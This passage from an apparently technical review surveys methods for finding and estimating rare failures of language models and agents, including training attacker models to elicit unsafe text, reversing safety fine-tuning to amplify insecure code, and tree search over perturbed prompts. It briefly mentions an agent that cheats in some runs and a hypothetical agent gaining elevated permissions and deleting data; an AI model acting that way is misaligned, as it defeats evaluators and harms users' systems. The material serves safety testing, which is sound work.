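3. A program can judge whether a run failed and grade how close it came.
4. A related system fails more often, and in similar ways.
5. Over long runs, guided search finds failures with fewer runs than random sampling.

No method needs all five assumptions. Falsification can ignore probabilities because any failure counts, however unlikely. Tree search needs replay and a graded score. Estimating the failure rate requires probabilities, and a related system that fails more often makes the estimate practical.

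*Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) describes an agent as a language model combined with a *runtime*, the program that connects the model to its tools. At each step, the runtime gives the model the history of the task, the model writes text, and the runtime turns that text into an action. If the action is a tool call, the tool returns a result and may also change the environment, for example by deleting a file.

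### Resetting and replaying a run

AST relies on a simulator that can be reset to its starting state (*Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, 2023) and then replayed from a list of seeds.

A language model by itself is easier to replay than most simulators. Each *token* (a word or piece of a word) depends only on the text so far and a random draw, so a tester can save the whole state by saving the text. The tester can then restart an answer from its fortieth token as often as needed, without regenerating the first 39.

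To restart an agent from an earlier point, the tester has to restore its environment as well as the conversation. If the agent has deleted a file and the tester restores only the conversation, the conversation may not match the files. Restoring both is feasible for programming tasks in a sealed container, and Shen and colleagues restarted coding agents from the middle of failed runs. It isn't feasible when the agent has sent an email or changed an account on a live website, unless the tester replaces those services with simulated ones.

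Another problem is that the same input can produce different outputs. Testers who reach a model only through its provider's interface often can't control its random seeds, so they can't replay a run from its seeds. Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, stored the model's answers instead.

One study applied AST to small open-weight models that drive a car on a simulated highway. The model reads a description of its own car and the five nearest vehicles, then changes lane to the left or right, keeps going, speeds up or slows down. The search program chooses a cautious or an aggressive instruction and can remove up to three of the four kinds of sensor reading (position, speed, acceleration and lane). It can also remove examples of past decisions, add noise to the description, and shuffle the order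 of its details. The two instructions, 15 possible sets of sensor readings and eight combinations of the other three changes give 240 settings.

Monte Carlo tree search moves through these settings one change at a time. At each new setting, the program collects and stores five answers from the model, which it reuses if the search returns to that setting by another route. The reward for each change is the increase in a score that measures how bad the answers are, so the rewards along a path add up to the score of its last setting.

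Storing the answers keeps the search tree consistent, but it also preserves any sampling error in the five draws. Chakraborty and colleagues count a setting as highly diverse, here called *unstable*, if the five answers contain more than two different actions. A model that chooses among three actions with equal probability meets this condition in only 62% of sets of five, and in the other 38% the search treats the setting as fairly stable from then on. An engineer who reruns the prompt later will also get new answers, whereas a list of AST seeds reproduces the same failure each time.

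*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also ran tree search over stored answers, but kept only one answer per question. A single answer can't distinguish a mistake the model always makes from one it makes once in ten tries.

Neither study had to restore an environment, because ProbeLLM uses separate questions and Chakraborty and colleagues ran each search on a single frozen moment of a drive. The assumption that a tester can restore the environment therefore holds for text and for agents whose entire environment the tester can copy, but it fails for agents that act on live services.

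### The probability of a disturbance

An agent's run has three sources of chance: the model's random choice of tokens, what users write, and what tools and websites return.

The disturbance model is exact for the language model's own choices, because the probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, which anyone with the model's weights can compute. Testers of collision avoidance software had a less exact disturbance model, because they had to estimate pilots' behaviour from radar records.

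Even with exact probabilities, the most likely failure may be a strange one. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) studied a small model trained on children's stories and looked for stories that were very hard to read. Many of the hardest ones also had a high probability because they repeated the same syllable dozens of times, and the model assigns a high probability to each repetition once the pattern has started. Dorman and colleagues note that no human would write such text. A tester who searched only for the most likely unreadable story would find this kind and learn little about the others.

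What users write has no such model. Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, substitute the tested model's own probabilities. They train a second language model to write prompts that lead the tested model to produce unsafe text. Its reward is the sum of three terms:

- α times the unsafety of the tested model's reply, as scored by the safety classifier Llama Guard 3
- ζ times the unsafety of the prompt and the reply taken together
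- γ times the average log-probability per token of the prompt, according to the tested model

The third term rewards prompts that are probable as text. Without it, such training often produces garbled prompts that nobody would type. Hardy and colleagues argue that probable prompts matter more because they are harder to filter out and more likely to come up in harmless use.

This likelihood term differs from the one in AST in two ways. First, it averages the log-probabilities of the tokens, whereas AST sums the log densities. A 20-token prompt with an average log-probability of −2 scores better than a 5-token prompt with an average of −3, but their totals are −40 and −15, so the shorter prompt is about 70 billion times as probable. The average measures how natural the text looks, which helps in finding readable prompts, but it doesn't rank prompts by how often they would occur.

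The other difference is which model supplies the probabilities. Hardy and colleagues tested language models that had not yet been trained as assistants, and they used the tested model's own probabilities, which show how often it would produce the prompt itself when continuing a text. The people who use an assistant write differently from the model, and a request that thousands of them make every day may be improbable as a continuation of the conversation. Taking the probabilities from a model fitted to real requests would bring the reward closer to AST's, but the developer would need a representative record of those requests.

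Chakraborty and colleagues use no probabilities. Their reward treats the loss of any sensor the same, and they suggest adding a penalty for sensors that rarely fail. That would work for sensors, because an engineer can count how often they fail, but it makes less sense for the wording of the prompt. In their manual tests, the order of the details in the prompt drastically affected the models' answers. The developer chooses that order, so it has no natural frequency and should be settled before deployment.

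The assumption that a disturbance model is available holds for the language model's own randomness and, with enough records, for faulty sensors and tools. None of these studies included a disturbance model for users or for websites that someone may have written to mislead the agent.

### Judging and grading failure

Many failures in single answers are easy to judge. ProbeLLM uses only questions whose answers it has verified, partly by searching the web and running code. A program can check whether code passes its tests. Judging an agent is harder, because a run can reach the right end state by forbidden means.

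The judge's error rate limits how rare a failure a tester can measure. If an agent fails once in 100,000 runs and the judge wrongly flags one safe run in 1,000, then 99% of the flagged runs are mistakes, and the measured rate is about 100 times too high. A search makes this worse because it returns to whatever the judge flags. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by choosing events that a program can check without error, such as whether a given word appears in the answer. This makes the results trustworthy, but the events differ somewhat from real failures.

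Grading requires a number that changes before the first failure. Chakraborty and colleagues tried three scores. Entropy and action diversity measure how much the five answers differ. Both are easy to compute, but they don't measure failure. A model that alternates between changing lane and slowing down gets a bad score even if both actions are safe, and a model that chooses to accelerate into the car ahead all five times gets the best possible score. The third score is the negative of the average reward that the simulator gives for the chosen actions. It measures danger more directly, but the tester needs a formula for how good each action is.

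ProbeLLM gets a graded score from pass–fail results by pooling related questions. Each question in its search tree is scored by the share of its variants that the model got wrong, plus a bonus if the search has rarely tried it. The search can then favour a question with six failures in ten variants over one with two in ten. This works when failures are common, but if a model fails one variant in 10,000, nearly every question has a failure share of zero.

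In theory, the best score for a partly finished run is the probability that it will end in failure. Yang and colleagues point out that calculating this score exactly is at least as hard as the original problem, because the score before the first token is the failure probability itself. For an answer of only ten tokens from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the exact calculation would require summing over about 10⁴⁷ possible texts.

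They propose separating the definition of failure from the signal that guides the search. The definition can be a yes-or-no condition, such as "the agent obtained elevated permissions and deleted important data". The signal only has to guide the search toward that outcome. In their example, it could be the probability that the agent issues a delete command, which the full failure requires. Some runs with a high signal will be harmless because the agent lacked permission, and these only waste samples. Missing one route to the failure would be worse, because the search would neglect that route. Milestones served a similar purpose in falsification, and both require an engineer to know in advance what a failure involves.

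The data-deletion case is a thought experiment, and the tests used words in short texts. The premise therefore holds only in part for agents. A program can often check the end state of a task, but researchers must develop a graded signal for each kind of failure.

### Related systems that fail more often

ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day (Liu, Didier et al., 2026, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*). At that scale, a failure that happens once in a million answers would occur about 2,500 times a day. Developers mostly look for such failures by plain sampling. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a test by Schoen and co-authors in which one model showed no misgrading in 2,800 runs. By the 3/n rule, this establishes only that the rate is below about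 one in 930.

DeepMind trained its failure predictor on data from weaker versions of an agent, which failed more often. With a language model, the tester can alter the model until the failure is common. The tester can then use importance sampling to estimate the original model's failure rate, drawing answers from the altered model and weighting each failing one to correct for the change.

Yang and colleagues build the altered model with *iterative unalignment*, which trains a copy of the original model to raise the guiding signal, with a penalty for departing from the original's token probabilities. The penalty gets stronger when the weights become uneven. Training on one event takes 38,400 sampled answers.

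The measure of success was the number of answers needed to get within a factor of ten of the true probability in 95% of attempts. The true probabilities came from a shortcut that works only for simple events, such as a particular word appearing. The model assigns some probability to the target word at every position in an ordinary answer, so adding up these probabilities until the word first appears gives a good estimate, even if the word never appears. The table shows results for GPT-2 answers ten tokens long. The saving takes into account the computation needed for training.

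| Event | Probability | Answers needed, plain sampling | Answers needed, altered model | Saving in computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One given word appears (average of ten words) | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 87 million | 349 | 1,750 times |
| Three given words appear in a set order | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times |
| Three given words appear in any order | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 times |

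Part of the drop from the first row to the others occurs because the events are less rare. For the most common three-word events, training took far more computation than it saved. But the event with no set order was also harder, because its words can come in six orders and the altered model has to produce all of them. An agent can usually reach a bad outcome in many more than six ways.

Length is the other difficulty, because the weight is a product with one factor per token. If the altered model makes each token of a failing answer 20% less likely than the original does, the answer's weight after 50 tokens is about 70,000. In an agent's run of 10,000 tokens, a shortfall of only 0.1% per token gives a weight of about 22,000. Yang and colleagues found that their gains held up from 10 to 50 tokens, which is encouraging, but an agent's run is far longer. Their penalty limits the weights that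 the tester sees but, as they acknowledge, it can't reveal failing answers that the altered model has stopped producing.

#### Undoing a safety fine-tune

Reichherzer and colleagues avoid training by using a pair of models that the developer already has: one from before a round of safety training, M, and one from after it, N. The training changed the token probabilities in a direction that made the failure rarer, so pushing them the opposite way should make it more common. For each possible next token u, their sampler uses

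log p_α(u) = log p_M(u) + α [log p_M(u) − log p_N(u)] − log Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Setting α to −1 gives the safety-trained model, 0 gives the earlier one, and positive values go beyond it. If safety training cut the probability of an insecure token from 1% to 0.1%, then α = 1 raises it to about 9% and α = 2 to about 51%.

In the main example, Qwen3-8B has to write code that compares two secret codes. A safe comparison always takes the same time, but an ordinary equality test is unsafe because its running time can leak information about the secret. Typically, neither the earlier model nor the safety-trained model fails in 2,000 attempts. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 attempts failed.

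The method, called ALE, can estimate the failure rate at α = −1 from those 124 failures in two ways. One is importance sampling. The other assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate is linear in α and extrapolates. The slope at α = 4.5 is the average, over the failing answers, of how fast each answer's log-probability changes with α, which can be computed from the token probabilities already available. If the slope were 1.5, going from 4.5 to −1 would divide the failure rate by e^8.25, from 12% to about 3 in 100,000. Because the extrapolation is long, a 10% error in the slope would change this estimate by a factor of 2.3.

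Of 41 extrapolated failure rates checked against direct counts, 37 were within a factor of three. The importance sampling estimates were accurate on short expressions, where a failure takes a single form. On longer programs, their accuracy depended on coverage, the share of the real model's failing programs that also appeared among the amplified failures. The table shows the estimate divided by the direct count for six of the 12 longer-program rates, so a value of 1 means the two match.

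| Counted failure rate | Coverage | Extrapolation | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 in 10,000 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 1.0 in 10,000 | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 0.8 in 10,000 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 39 in 10,000 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 0.9 in 10,000 | 94% | 1.86 | 0.80 |
| 72 in 10,000 | 100% | 1.21 | 0.94 |

In the top row, importance sampling gave a failure rate about 75 times too low, and its 95% interval ran only from 0.008 to 0.02. The tester would have been confident and badly wrong, as in the wind-drift example with an unsuspected failure on the left. The tester also can't use coverage to detect the error, because calculating it requires the direct counts that the method is meant to replace. Reichherzer and colleagues report both estimates because a large gap between them is a partial warning, but in the third row both were far too low.

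ALE needs the full token probabilities of both models, so it suits developers and auditors of open-weight models. The experiments cover one model, fixed prompts and short pieces of code.

#### Estimates from the original model

Two other methods don't need an altered model. Dorman and colleagues sample from the original model and select which answers to keep. They start with one answer, cut it at some point, let the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the new version using a score that favours the rare behaviour. After many rounds, they correct for the known strength of this preference to estimate how common each kind of answer is in ordinary sampling. Using about as many generated tokens as four million ordinary stories, the method measured probabilities orders of magnitude lower than plain sampling could. For the rarest answers, some estimates changed by almost 100% when the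 number of rounds doubled, so these are probably right only to within an order of magnitude.

Searching by small edits tends to miss failures that look nothing like the current answer. Yang and colleagues tested this method on their word events with 1.38 times the computing budget of their own method, and it found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

The weighted ensemble method of Liu and colleagues is closer to multilevel splitting. It writes many answers at once, pauses at checkpoints, and groups the partial answers by how likely they seem to lead to the failure. It then copies answers in small groups and drops some from large ones, keeping each group's total weight fixed. Suppose 98 of 100 partial answers look ordinary and two look risky. The method might continue with 50 of each, giving each ordinary answer a weight of 0.0196 and each risky one a weight of 0.0004.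 If five risky answers and no ordinary ones end in failure, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.2%.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average however the program groups the answers, though a bad grouping makes it noisier. The method never samples from a distorted model, so it avoids the enormous weights of long answers. Its efficiency depends on identifying risky partial answers early, which they do using the model's internal activations. This may be hard for agents, because Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that predictors could barely distinguish failing from passing runs of the same task in the first few steps. A tester would also have to copy the agent's environment along with each partial run.

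#### From one prompt to many

All of these estimates concern the failure rate for given prompts, but a deployed model receives millions of different ones. According to Dorman and colleagues, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) uses estimates for a small set of test prompts to predict the rates for a much larger set in deployment, and applies this method to Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 models. The method extrapolates over the number of queries, whereas ALE extrapolates over the strength of the safety training.

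A rare-event method could estimate how often each test prompt causes a failure, and the forecast could extrapolate from those results. But the forecast needs test prompts that resemble real ones. If one prompt in 10,000 causes a failure half the time and no other prompt ever does, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of missing that prompt, which leaves nothing to extrapolate from. The problem is again the lack of a disturbance model for users.

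For single answers, a tester with access to the weights can nearly always make a related system that fails more often, but it is much less certain that the system will fail in the same ways. For multi-step agents, the evidence is that two coding models tended to fail the same tasks, which doesn't justify reweighting whole runs of one model to represent runs of another.

### Search over long runs

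AST has its clearest advantage when a failure requires a sequence of individually unremarkable events. Chakraborty and colleagues' searches couldn't use this advantage because each one varied how the prompt described a single moment of a drive, so the model's answer never changed what happened next.

The table compares a search of nearly all 240 settings with two partial searches of about 60 settings each. It gives the share of tested settings that were unstable, averaged over three models and 20 moments.

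| Search | Iterations | Guided by action diversity | Guided by entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all settings | 1,000 | 45% | 46% |
| A quarter, up to seven changes deep | 64 | 45% | 45% |
| A quarter, up to five changes deep | 100 | 43% | 47% |

Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that partial searches are efficient because they give about the same results as the full search for a quarter of the work. But 60 settings drawn at random would also contain, on average, the same share of unstable settings as the full set. A search that had learned where the unstable settings are should have found a higher share. For Qwen 3.0 8B, the steadiest of the three models, a much higher share was possible, because only 24% of all settings were unstable. In the partial searches, between 18% and 27% of the tested settings were unstable. Tree search might still be better than random choice at finding the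 single worst setting, which these shares don't measure.

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the results on complete drives. For each new moment, the program found the most similar of the 20 stored moments and used its tree to choose a prompt. Over ten drives with Qwen, prompts chosen with the simulator's reward could make the model crash the car, but not consistently, probably because the new moments differed too much from the stored ones. The researchers also used the trees to predict when a model's answers would be unstable, with an AUROC from 0.45 to 0.88 depending on the model and the type of tree. In the complete drives, the model's decisions affected what happened next, but the search had already finished. The researchers leave a search that also controls the other cars over several steps to future work.

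ProbeLLM uses a tree search that alternates between writing questions on new topics and writing variants of questions that the model got wrong. With GPT-5.2 writing the questions and Llama 3.1 8B answering, the answers were wrong 71% to 90% of the time on five benchmarks, compared with 38% to 67% for AutoDetect and 35% to 46% for PAIR, two other automated methods. Questions from deeper in the tree produced more errors on four of the five benchmarks, which is some evidence that the search helps. The comparison with AutoDetect and PAIR can't separate the effect of the tree search from that of the web search and code tools that ProbeLLM uses to write its questions. A fairer baseline would give the same question writer the same tools but no tree search.

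These failures were also common, with error rates from 31% to 90% across 12 models, so a tester doesn't need a guided search to find them.

ASTPrompter comes closer to a long run because its attacking model and the tested model take turns for three rounds. Hardy and colleagues compared the trained attacker with an untrained one and other baselines. The trained attacker caused unsafe text up to 5.2 times as often as earlier methods. So a learned adversary can beat sampling over several turns of text, at least on models without safety training, which produced unsafe text in 22% to 75.8% of cases.

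Thompson sampling was used on multi-step agents only to choose which tasks to run. No study described here compared a search that steers a tool-using agent through a long task with random runs using the same resources.

Such a search would be expensive. Chakraborty and colleagues estimate that 24,000 answers can cost more than $100, or about 0.4 cents each. At that price, a run with 50 decisions costs about 21 cents, and the 2,000 iterations that AST used for each pair of aircraft would cost about $400 for a single starting situation. The same money would buy 2,000 random runs, which have a 95% chance of showing any failure that happens at least once in about 670 runs. Random testing would catch an agent that cheats in 0.8% of runs, like the best one in Gray Swan's tests, after 125 runs on average. Tree search would be worth the money only for failures much rarer than that, which are also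 the ones where the tester most needs a graded signal and an environment that resets.
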